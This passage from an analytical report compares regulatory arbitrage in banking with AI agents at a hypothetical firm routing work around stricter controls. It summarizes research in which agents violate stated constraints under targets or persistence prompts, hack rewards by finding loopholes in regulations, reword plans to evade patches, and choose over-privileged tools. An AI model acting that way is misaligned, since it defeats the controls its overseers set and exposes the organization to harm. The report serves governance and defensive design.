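Cetorelli and Kundu suggest setting standards for a group's important nonbanks, limiting how much equity a parent can take out of them, and monitoring internal flows more closely. But a parent that can't move capital freely may have to sell shares when it would rather not, and groups may benefit from having both banks and nonbanks. Bai, Campello and Muthukrishnan (2026), in *Loan-funded Loans*, found that groups with both performed better overall, and that competition from the nonbanks for internal loans made the banks use those loans with more discipline. This doesn't show that the groups were safer, but it is a reason not to treat every internal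 transfer as an attempt to avoid the rules.

### Banks that rate their own risks

A bank can also reduce the cost of a rule without moving business, if the rule relies on the bank's own description of its business. Under Basel II, the agreement before Basel III, banks could use their own supervisor-approved models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan.

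German banks switched to their own models gradually, so for a time the same bank had some loans under the new method and some under the old. Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared them in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). The banks reported lower default risks for loans under the new method, yet those loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models indicated.

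Calder would face the same problem if it let departments rate their own AI tasks and required approval only for those rated high-risk. Finance could avoid the $30 approval by rating a payroll query as low-risk, without sending it to IT, so nothing unusual would appear in the logs of hand-offs between agents. Someone outside finance would have to compare a sample of the ratings with what the queries exposed, much as Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared predicted defaults with real ones.

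### What carries over to AI work

Two of the reasons leakage is stronger inside a banking group also apply inside a company. Calder's departments already work together, and their agents can hand over a task for about a dollar. An outside contractor would first need a contract and access to the payroll database. A stricter rule in the finance department is therefore more likely to move work to IT than to another company, although nobody has measured this for AI.

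The US case suggests a problem that Calder could easily miss. Suppose ten employees check the work of its agents, four in finance and six in IT. Finance then adopts a stricter rule that requires seven checkers. Calder transfers three people from IT instead of hiring, just as the banking groups moved equity instead of selling shares. Every payroll query stays in finance, where the checking improves, but IT now has three people to read the logs that six used to read.

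An investigator who looked only for queries leaving finance would find no leakage. A company-wide count of reviewers would also show no change, because Calder still has ten. To notice the shift, Calder would have to track review hours and errors in each department. If IT's agents caused a serious incident, Calder might have to send the three reviewers back, leaving finance short of the seven its rule requires.

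Labels that follow each task would not prevent this, because no task has moved. Requiring a minimum amount of review in every department would prevent it. This requirement resembles the standards that Cetorelli and Kundu propose for nonbanks. Defenders of local rules could accept such a minimum if it reflected the risk of each department's work, since IT may have had more reviewers than it needed.

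Cetorelli and Kundu expect their mechanism to appear wherever one owner has several units under unequal rules. They mention nursing homes whose operators moved profits to property and management companies under the same ownership, where price regulators would not see them. But their data cover only banking groups, where the resource being moved is capital. A dollar of equity absorbs a loss equally well in any unit, whereas an IT specialist who reviews work for finance may not recognize a suspicious payroll query. Calder would therefore gain less from each reviewer it transferred to finance than a bank gains from new equity, so it has more reason to hire. If software did most of the checking, Calder could run more copies for finance without taking any from IT.

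## Whether work moves between countries and supervisors, and whether that adds risk

Unequal rules also affect which supervisor a bank chooses and which countries it enters. New US banks open more often in states with lenient supervisors, and US banking groups are more likely to own subsidiaries in countries with light regulation. Economists agree more about whether banks move this way than about whether it does harm, partly because they measure harm to different people. All their evidence comes from banking.

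### One rulebook, two supervisors

Two departments with the same written rule can still enforce it differently, as when Calder's IT staff never read the logs. Such differences can be measured in US bank supervision. About 80 percent of US commercial banks have state charters, and the state's banking department and a federal supervisor apply the same safety rules to each of them. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC for the rest. Since the mid-1990s, the state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year.

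Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The acronym stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with a poor rating may pay more for deposit insurance and have more trouble getting approval for a merger.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Amit Seru, one of the four economists who wrote it, wants fewer overlapping supervisors.

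Comparing different banks under different supervisors would have been misleading, because banks can choose their supervisor by choosing their charter. Suppose a lenient supervisor rates every bank half a point better than a strict one would. If the banks that choose the lenient supervisor are half a point weaker, both groups have the same average rating, and the averages don't show the leniency. When the two supervisors take turns at the same bank, its rating shifts by half a point each time they switch. The turns follow a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's condition, so over many banks and 15 years, bad news should arrive about as often during a state supervisor's turn as during a federal one's.

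The table shows which supervisor was responsible when a rating changed.

| Rating change | Federal supervisors | State supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of banks under the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades of banks under the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

In the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) say federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The counts in the table give a ratio of 1.6 for all banks and 2.7 for those under the Federal Reserve. The gap was widest in the score for management, which leaves the most room for an examiner's judgment.

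When the stricter federal supervisors took their turn, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, although the effects were small. Their lending grew as fast as before in the short run. Some of their figures began to change two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks prepare for the stricter examiner, the difference in ratings understates how much stricter that examiner is.

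Calder could run the same test. Reviewers from finance and IT would take turns reading the logs of the same agents, and the company would compare how many problems each group reported. This would show how much the two departments differ in enforcement, without comparing payroll queries with database maintenance.

### What leniency costs

States with lenient supervisors had more bank failures. In states where the failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings of banks was about 40 percent larger. Banks in lenient states had also repaid less of the government's crisis aid by September 2012, and the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks in those states at larger discounts.

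These comparisons do not prove that leniency caused the failures. The calendar determined which supervisor examined a bank, but nothing comparable determined which states had lenient supervisors. A weak local economy could explain both the leniency and the failures. Agarwal and colleagues also found that state supervisors were about 50 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher.

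The records of individual banks provide better evidence. A bank was 40 percent more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5 for each standard deviation by which federal supervisors rated it worse than state supervisors did. The result held after the economists accounted for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction. But federal examiners may have noticed trouble sooner, which would make their ratings more accurate without meaning that the state's leniency caused the trouble.

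Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation, when federal supervisors went from examining these banks in every cycle to examining them in every other cycle. They compared the two years before the change with the two years after it, and used similar national banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mostly make home loans), whose supervision had not changed, as a control group. Banks that entered the rotation received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital relative to their assets. A strict supervisor who shares the work therefore seems to lose some control even if no bank moves. If IT took over reading Calder's payroll logs from finance every second week, the company should likewise expect weaker protection.

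Concern for the local economy had the largest measured effect on how lenient the states were, since closing a bank means fewer local jobs and loans. Resources also mattered. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, rated banks more like the federal supervisors did. An IT reviewer at Calder may be lenient for the same two reasons, because she works beside the people whose agents she would be stopping and nobody has taught her what a suspicious payroll query looks like.

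### The state supervisors' objections

In March 2012, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors wrote to the economists about an earlier draft, objecting mainly that they had misunderstood how examinations work. It said that state and federal supervisors talk throughout, that examiners from both often take part, and that the "lead agency" in a joint examination manages the process but does not set the rating alone. In *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly told Rehm that the alternation between state and federal supervisors mostly determines who signs the report and discusses it with the banker.

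This objection is weaker than it first appears. If both agencies contributed to every rating, the ratings should hardly change when one agency replaces the other, so cooperation would make the measured gap too small. The later version of the study also reports the same results without the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are standard.

CSBS also objected that a bank's condition can change in the months between two examinations. Seru replied, in Rehm, that over 15 years such changes should not consistently go in one direction. That is persuasive, because there is no reason to expect economic shocks to be timed to federal examinations.

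A third objection was that, in the draft's figures, the FDIC made more upgrades than the states as well as more downgrades, which looks more like a readiness to change ratings than strictness. In the later version, state supervisors made most of the upgrades for both groups of banks, which is more consistent with state leniency.

The letter argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily a better one, because bank supervision is "as much about art as it is about science" and state examiners know local conditions that a national agency may miss. Agarwal and colleagues can answer this only in part. The link between the ratings gap and later distress suggests that the federal ratings contained useful information. But they concede that an economy with healthy risk-taking will have some problem banks, so they cannot say which supervisor was closer to the right level of strictness.

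CSBS's strongest objection was about motives. The 2012 abstract by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues gave regulatory capture, or banks' undue influence on their supervisors, as a partial explanation. The letter called this insulting and unsupported, and Seru conceded to Rehm that he had no conclusive evidence. By 2014, Agarwal and colleagues reported no support for explanations based on self-interest, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter.

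The letter also disputed the focus on small state banks. They did not destabilize the financial system in 2008, while the largest banks, which had federal supervisors, needed public rescues. CSBS cited FDIC minutes from November 2008 showing that Citigroup's liquidity rating was only a 3 when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of funds. The head of the OCC explained that the rating was set in anticipation of the rescue under discussion. The example does not refute the comparison of small banks, but it shows that a supervisor can be stricter than its counterpart in one place and still too lenient in another. Calder should therefore not assume that finance's enforcement is adequate because it is better than IT's.

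### Choosing a supervisor

The rotation measures how much supervisors differ in strictness, but not whether banks move in response, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at where new banks opened and where existing ones relocated. After adjusting for how many banks a state already had, they found that states that gained more banks had more lenient supervisors relative to federal ones. They did not establish which came first, and a state that wanted to attract banks might have both welcomed new ones and supervised them leniently. State banking departments compete for business and often advertise that they are more accessible than national supervisors.

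Existing banks can also switch between state and national charters, and large banks have done so in both directions. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor JPMorgan Chase returned to a national one in 2004. Several earlier studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite suggest that banks switch to find softer supervisors. But among the rotating banks, relocations and charter switches were rare and did not depend on which supervisor was in charge at the time.

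The costs of switching supervisors are mostly fixed, so for a large bank they are smaller relative to its size. State supervisors were about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward banks one standard deviation larger than average. They may have feared losing those banks. But large banks also pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

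In 2007, Countrywide Financial, then one of the largest US mortgage lenders, became a thrift, which moved it from supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attribute the move to friction with both earlier supervisors. The OCC had begun to look more closely at property appraisals, which make a home loan seem safer than it is when they are inflated. The Federal Reserve had criticized option adjustable-rate mortgages, which can let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grows.

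A loan with an inflated appraisal is equally risky under any supervisor, so the case closely fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage. It also shows that a company can find a more lenient supervisor without leaving the federal system. Much of Countrywide's lending predated the switch, so the case does not show that the OTS caused the company's later losses. According to SIEPR, Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis in response to the collapse of Washington Mutual, another lender the OTS had supervised.

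A bank that changes its charter moves its whole business and accepts everything the new charter requires and allows. Agarwal and colleagues infer that banks which keep national charters must get benefits that outweigh more lenient state supervision. Large banks, for example, prefer a national charter because it spares them from dealing with a different supervisor in each state. An agent at Calder can move a single query, so the rarity of charter switches is weak evidence that agents would not move work.

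### Countries with lighter rules

A bank can choose which country's rules mainly apply to each foreign office by opening either a branch, which follows more of the home country's rules, or a subsidiary, which mainly follows the host country's. Before 2008, the UK was often stricter than foreign banks' home countries, so branches there gave those banks lighter rules. When a bank's home country is stricter, a subsidiary gives it lighter rules.

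Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020), in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, studied the second case. They followed 135 US bank holding companies, which had 8,194 foreign subsidiaries between 1995 and 2013. They used four World Bank surveys to score each host country on how far it restricts banks' activities outside lending, how strictly it regulates capital, and how much power its supervisors have to intervene. On average, the United States was stricter than the other countries.

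In a typical year, a holding company had a subsidiary in 7 percent of the countries in the sample. It was 1.2 percentage points, or about a sixth, more likely to have one in a country whose rules were one standard deviation lighter. This estimate compares countries for the same company in the same year and controls for each country's size, wealth, trade with the United States, distance, language and quality of government.

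If US banks were drawn to lightly regulated countries for some other reason, they should have opened more branches there too. Frame and colleagues found only a weak and fragile link between light regulation and branches, and it came entirely from Great Britain. The pattern is therefore strongest for the kind of office that lets a US bank use the lighter rule.

The presence of US banks might have loosened a country's rules, rather than lighter rules attracting the banks. To address this, Frame and colleagues predicted each country's rules from other information, such as its neighbors' rules in an earlier survey or its history of banking crises. All four versions of this test still linked lighter rules to more subsidiaries. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, which ranged from roughly half a percentage point to about five.

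There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. They rate Canada and New Zealand among the most lightly regulated countries and Mauritius among the strictest, which most people would not expect. A survey of formal rules and powers can miss how supervisors use them, and this can matter a lot, as the US rotation shows. The study also leaves out the Cayman Islands, a major destination for US subsidiaries, for lack of data.

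Two studies summarized by Frame and colleagues find similar movement in money. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) examined flows of funds between banks in different countries and found a pattern consistent with regulatory arbitrage. Temesvary (2018) found that US banks lend less to countries with stricter bank regulation, and that the banks that follow this pattern earn more from their foreign business. Together with the evidence on subsidiaries, these findings make it likely that some banking moves across borders toward lighter rules. None of these studies measures leakage, because none starts from a known cut in one country and counts how much of it reappeared in another.

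### Riskier loans and riskier parents

If a bank only relocates business it would have done anyway, total risk may not change. Ongena, Popov and Udell, in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, examined whether the business itself changes, using data on lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 European countries. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but less strongly. Popov (2012), in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, warned that a country that curbs risk in its own market may push it into others.

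Not all of their results fit that explanation. Banks also had lower standards abroad when their home markets had lower barriers to new competitors, which is a lighter rule. Competition at home may have reduced profits and encouraged banks to take risks elsewhere. This finding is less certain than the one about restricted activities, because a 2011 draft by Ongena, Popov and Udell linked lower standards to higher barriers instead.

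The association was stronger when home supervisors were less effective. Good supervision at home may therefore restrain what a bank does abroad, as supporters of consolidated supervision hope. Similarly, finance at Calder could limit the damage from hand-offs by monitoring what its own agents send out, even if it had no influence over IT.

Frame and colleagues measured risk at the parent company, mainly using value at risk, the loss in share value that a company should exceed only 5 percent of the time. This loss averaged 5.6 percent. When a group's subsidiaries were in countries with rules one standard deviation lighter, it rose to about 6.3 percent, and the group's contribution to risk in the US financial system rose by about a tenth. Only 64 of the 135 companies had the necessary data.

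In the year after a company opened its first subsidiary in a country, its risk also rose more if that country had lighter rules, and the difference was still visible after four years. This makes it less likely that companies in lightly regulated countries were just riskier to begin with.

The effect depends on which kind of rule is lighter, though. The table uses Frame and colleagues' estimates to show the effect when each kind is one standard deviation lighter.

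| Lighter rule in the host country | Chance of a subsidiary | Parent's value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer restrictions on activities | 1.2 points higher | No clear change |
| Looser capital regulation | 0.5 points higher | About 11% higher |
| Weaker supervisory powers | 0.7 points higher | About 10% higher |

The freedom to enter other businesses attracted the most subsidiaries but did not clearly make the parent riskier, perhaps because a wider range of business spreads risk. The rules that were linked to risk attracted fewer subsidiaries. The amount of work that moves can therefore be a poor measure of harm. Calder should worry more about 20 tasks that left finance to avoid the payroll approval than about 500 that left to avoid a formatting check.

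Frame and colleagues found that lighter rules abroad were associated with higher risk even at companies with good risk management, and that the association was about 50% stronger at companies with weak risk management. The weakly managed companies were less likely to have subsidiaries in lightly regulated countries, perhaps because they avoided those countries or because US supervisors stopped them from expanding. Frame and colleagues take some comfort from this because they consider the added risk largely confined to weakly managed companies, but their estimates support a more cautious reading.

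### Why the studies of acquisitions are more favorable

A bank can also enter a country by buying a bank that already operates there. According to Frame and colleagues, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) found that the buyers in such deals usually came from countries with stricter rules than their targets, as regulatory arbitrage would predict. Yet investors welcomed the deals. When the banks announced a deal, the target's share price and the two banks' combined value rose more than the market, and the gains were larger when the buyer came from a stricter country.

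Banks may go abroad because strict rules at home sometimes block good business along with bad. In this benign view, set out in *Government regulation and cross border bank acquisitions* (2013), going abroad can benefit a bank's shareholders and put capital to better use if costly rules at home keep the bank from profitable investments. The other view is that these moves are harmful because banks go abroad to take risks their home supervisors would not allow.

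Share prices are not enough to determine which view is right, because shareholders receive the profits if a risky expansion succeeds, but depositors, deposit insurers and taxpayers may bear part of the loss if it fails. A deal could therefore raise the value of both banks and still make the public worse off.

But a 2016 study by Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada linked flows of money between countries' banks to lower systemic risk in the countries that received them, especially where regulation was weak. The table shows how the studies differ.

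| Study | What crossed borders | What the economists measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karolyi and Taboada | Purchases of foreign banks | Share prices around the announcement | Gains, larger for buyers from strict countries |
| Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada | Money flowing between countries' banks | Stability of the receiving country | Safer |
| Ongena and colleagues | Business loans by multinational banks | Lending standards abroad | Lower if activities were tightly restricted at home |
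| Frame and colleagues | Subsidiaries of US banking groups | Risk to the parent and the US financial system | Riskier |

Most of these results can be true at once. A US bank that enters a poorly supervised country may be better run than local banks, so the host becomes safer while the US parent takes on new risks. Ongena and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the others, because loans on looser standards should make the receiving country riskier. However, they studied business loans in 16 countries, where local supervision may have been too good for a foreign bank to improve on.

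How a bank enters a country may also matter. A purchase can place an existing, loosely supervised bank under a parent from a strict country, and the parent may bring its own controls. A new subsidiary has no existing business to improve. Calder's finance department would be doing something like a purchase if it took over an IT team and made the team follow finance's approval rule, but only sending that team payroll queries would improve nothing in IT.

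The evidence on international expansion in general is also mixed. Of the studies Frame and colleagues review, one links it to higher risk at US banks, another finds only a weak link for German banks, and a third finds that buying a foreign bank does not, on average, significantly change the buyer's risk. The added risk is therefore best established for US groups that set up subsidiaries in countries with looser capital regulation or weaker supervisors, rather than for cross-border banking in general.

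### Why many banks stay where they are

Most US banking groups had no subsidiary even in lightly regulated countries. They were more likely to have one in countries with large economies, developed credit markets and good government, so light rules were only one of many attractions. Like California's technology companies, banks can't choose a location's rules separately from its other features.

Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2016) gave a different reason in a study of US banks that issued trust-preferred securities, a mixture of debt and shares that US regulators allowed banking groups to count as capital. In their theory, each bank has a level of capital that suits its business, regardless of the rules. If that level is comfortably above the required minimum, the rule doesn't constrain the bank, so the bank has no reason to get around it. As they expected, constrained banks were more likely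 to issue the securities. The issuers were also riskier than other banks with the same amount of regulatory capital, and the financial crisis hurt them more.

If the same is true of AI work, the work that leaves a strict department will come disproportionately from people who would not have taken the precaution on their own. Suppose a careful analyst at Calder values finance's approval at $20 because the approver catches mistakes that would embarrass her. The approval's net cost to her is then $10 instead of $30, only $4 more than IT's controls. Even with an agent to make the hand-off, moving the query costs $5, including the expected penalty, so she keeps it in finance. A careless colleague puts no value on the check, so for him the gap is the full $24, and he sends his query to IT. An agent that counts only time and money would also send the query to IT, even when it works for the careful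 analyst.

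## Whether AI agents seek out looser rules

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI agents seek out looser rules. A direct test would let an agent choose among units with different guardrails and record where it sent the work. The closest experiments offer agents a choice between weaker and more powerful tools, or set a target that agents can reach only by breaking a rule. Many agents take the more powerful tool or break the rule, but the rates differ so much between models and settings that nobody can use them to predict what an agent at Calder would do.

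Suppose finance's agent sends a payroll query to IT on its own. Its developers may have rewarded it in training for finishing tasks, which makes it more likely to take any route that finishes them. The analyst may have told it to work quickly or keep costs down. Or it may have no information that the two departments' rules differ, so it treats their agents as interchangeable. Calder can rewrite the analyst's instruction in a minute and give the agent the missing rules in an afternoon. A habit from training is harder to remove, because Calder buys its models from the companies that train them.

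### Agents that pick more powerful tools than they need

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses the term "constraint laundering" for the hand-off that Calder fears, in which an agent passes work to a less constrained agent to get around a firm rule. The term describes a possible failure that has not been measured.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its benchmark gives agents tools with different levels of access or authority, for tasks that the weaker tools can handle. Agents commonly chose a more powerful tool anyway, and did so more often after a weaker tool had temporarily failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after such failures.

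IT's database agent is a more powerful tool in this sense, because it is allowed to query any internal database. Waiting half a day for finance approval also interrupts the work, much as a failed tool does. But a powerful tool can have stricter checks than a weak one, so an agent that overuses powerful tools is not necessarily looking for lighter checks.

### Training that rewards results

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models often learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking.

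In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues examined whether the same training leads models to find loopholes in society's rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, covering subjects such as insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that later closed loopholes. Another 20 are invented regulations with deliberate loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those invented regulations into fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

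In each system, the training repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes six plans for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second AI model works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the consequences and calculates a score.
3. The software turns the scores into rewards and adjusts the model.
4. For each loophole that worked, the software writes a patch, a new rule that closes it, and adds the patch to the rules for the next round.

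A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. The reward for any other plan is

reward = eligibility + rank,

where eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and rank is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the plan with the others in its round. A new record can therefore earn up to 2, while repeating a closed loophole earns 0. This pushes the model toward loopholes that nobody has patched yet.

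A plan matched a real fix made by regulators if it relied on the weakness the fix had closed. After ten rounds, the model's plans had matched 61.25 percent of these fixes, and 90.85 percent of all the loophole plans matched a fix. An AI judge did the matching and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

The model had much of this ability before the extra training. When the unadjusted model wrote 60 plans in one batch, it matched 53.75 percent of the fixes. The real loopholes are also public, so the model may have read about them. In the fictional worlds, where that is less of a problem, the extra training did not help. The trained model matched 52.10 percent and the unadjusted one 60.60 percent.

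Models trained on the real regulations found more loopholes in the invented ones than models trained directly on the invented ones, by more than 15 percentage points at their best. This further supports the idea that training matters, since practice at scoring well under one set of rules seems to carry over to others. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's report on a security incident, which found that after training for persistence, agents seldom gave up on a task and more and more often tried forbidden methods when they could not solve it.

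### Why penalties and self-review did little

Liu and colleagues varied the penalties in the real regulations from zero to 20 times their original size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes at the highest setting. This is probably because a penalty lowers a plan's score only if the plan triggers it, so the model can learn to avoid the penalty instead of the loophole. If Calder penalized its agents for detected hand-offs, it could similarly train them to make hand-offs that nobody detects.

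Four technical safeguards applied during training also had limited effects. In three of the real systems, the model matched 70 percent of the fixes when trained without safeguards and 57 percent when trained with the most effective one. That safeguard made the model's plans less varied.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. It also almost never refused to write them, although it often refused when asked outright for a way to hack the same system. A request to finish payroll queries as fast as possible looks harmless too, so Calder should not expect a refusal.

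Patching helped less over time. In five systems that Liu and colleagues ran for 100 rounds, later plans often reused the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the new patch. If finance banned agents from sending "payroll queries" to IT, an agent might send the same request under another description. A rule attached to the payroll data itself, like the task labels described earlier, would be harder to get around by rewording the request.

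The study has several limits for Calder's purposes. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the leading closed ones. (Four other open-weight models matched 46 to 52 percent of the real fixes.) The models wrote plans but did not carry them out with tools, and each plan concerned one rule system, so no model had to choose between policy domains. Moving to the most favorable of several rule sets is one of ten types of loophole in the invented regulations, but the published match rates combine all ten.

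The results are therefore useful as a warning about how to train agents, but not as an estimate of leakage. If Calder trains its agents on their own completion times, it will reward every hand-off that avoids an approval. It could exclude tasks with such hand-offs from the training data, or count them as failures. Training can also discourage such behavior. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that training agents to prefer the weakest sufficient tool substantially reduced their unnecessary use of powerful ones, without harming their general abilities.

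### Instructions to reach a target

An agent may also look for a shortcut because someone has given it a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated work tasks in which the honest result falls short of a performance target. In one, an agent is supposed to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30. The agent's instructions include the ethical, legal or safety limits it must respect.

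Each task has one version that only mentions the target and another that orders the agent to reach it. The table shows the share of runs in which a panel of AI judges decided that the agent had intentionally violated its limits.

| Model | Target mentioned | Target ordered | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
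| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

The models violated their limits in an average of 29 percent of runs when the prompt mentioned the target and 33 percent when it ordered the agent to reach it. Softer wording alone would therefore not solve Calder's problem. The setting mattered much more. Two of the tasks involve nearly the same statistical check, but the models violated their limits in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant application.

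Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate fell in five of the nine model families that Li and colleagues compared, but it rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between two versions of Grok. Most of these models already have successors, so Calder would have to test the version it uses and retest after each update.

When later asked to judge their own violations, seven of the eleven models that had committed any called at least 82 percent of them unethical. That is far above the 37 percent in Liu and colleagues' study, probably because falsified data is easier to recognize as wrong than a plan that complies with every written rule. A hand-off to IT also complies with the written rules if finance's policy covers only finance's agents, so self-review would probably miss many such hand-offs.

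### Where the agent finds the rule

Finance's approval rule is in a policy document, and the analyst's request may not mention it. Lee and colleagues tested how much such an omission matters, using a benchmark of 97 scenarios in seven simulated organizations. In each scenario, the agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule. The rule is in an internal document that the task refers to in one version, and in the user's request in another.

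They also tested the effect of persistence. In those runs, the software told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule, on average and for four of the 12 open-weight models.

| Model | Rule in document | Rule in document, with persistence | Rule from user | Rule from user, with persistence |
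|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations in runs with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89 percent of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. About half of the violations that persistence added came before the software had sent the agent back to work at all, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them.

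The most common kind of violation in the sample resembles the payroll query. After the normal route was blocked, the agent used an emergency option that led to the same result with fewer checks, although the rules reserved that option for other situations.

A clear ban in the prompt can work very well. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave office tasks to two versions of GPT-5.6, with a target the agents could reach only by using a forbidden tool. The prompt named the tool and prohibited it, which left little to interpret, and the agents never used it in 840 runs. However, in only 30 of those runs did the agent find out that the tool would count toward the target while it could still use it.

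A good record in one setting does not guarantee a good record elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' tasks, but its successor, Opus 4.8, crossed the stated limits of its assignment in 54 of 180 runs in *ScopeBench* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly when they broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

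These rates may not apply to Calder's agent. They measure how often agents break rules, and an agent that never breaks a rule might still send a query to IT if no rule forbids it. The benchmarks also give the agent no honest way to succeed, while Calder's agent can wait half a day for an approval. No agent in the benchmarks is told to work quickly or cheaply, which is the instruction Calder's staff are most likely to give. Still, Calder could easily add a sentence to every payroll request saying that finance must approve it wherever it runs. The finance agent would have to include that sentence when it hands the query to IT, or IT's agent would again be relying on a document.

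### Agents that don't know the rules differ

Better training and gentler instructions won't help an agent that doesn't know finance requires an approval. The problem is usually missing information, because models can apply the right rule when they have the facts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment previously run on 61 US federal judges, about which state's law applied to a car accident. The model made no errors and followed the law significantly more often than the judges.

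Outside such experiments, people often don't mention which rules apply. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer a user's country partly from the language of the question and can give a fluent, plausible answer for the wrong country. Suppose a manager at Calder's head office asks for a ranking of job applicants in the language of the overseas office. An agent might assume that the overseas rules apply and skip the written assessment that the home country's law requires. The agent would then be following the looser rule, although neither it nor the manager was looking for one.

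Calder has to decide what the right answer is before it can supply the missing information. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where the system operates, where its servers are and where the people it affects live. It suggests giving agents an up-to-date database of local rules and stating in their instructions how to choose among those rules.

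Simple labels can change which tools agents choose. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested labels showing how much authority each tool carried. Some models had a measurable rate of using a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones, and the labels lowered that rate in every one of them. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the labels' content mattered, not just the extra text.

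Such labels could backfire if applied to departments. If Calder tells an agent that finance requires an approval and IT only keeps a log, and the analyst tells the agent to be quick, the agent has both the information and a reason to choose IT. It would be safer to label payroll data as needing finance's approval in every department, without comparing the departments.

### Teams in which no agent checks the whole task

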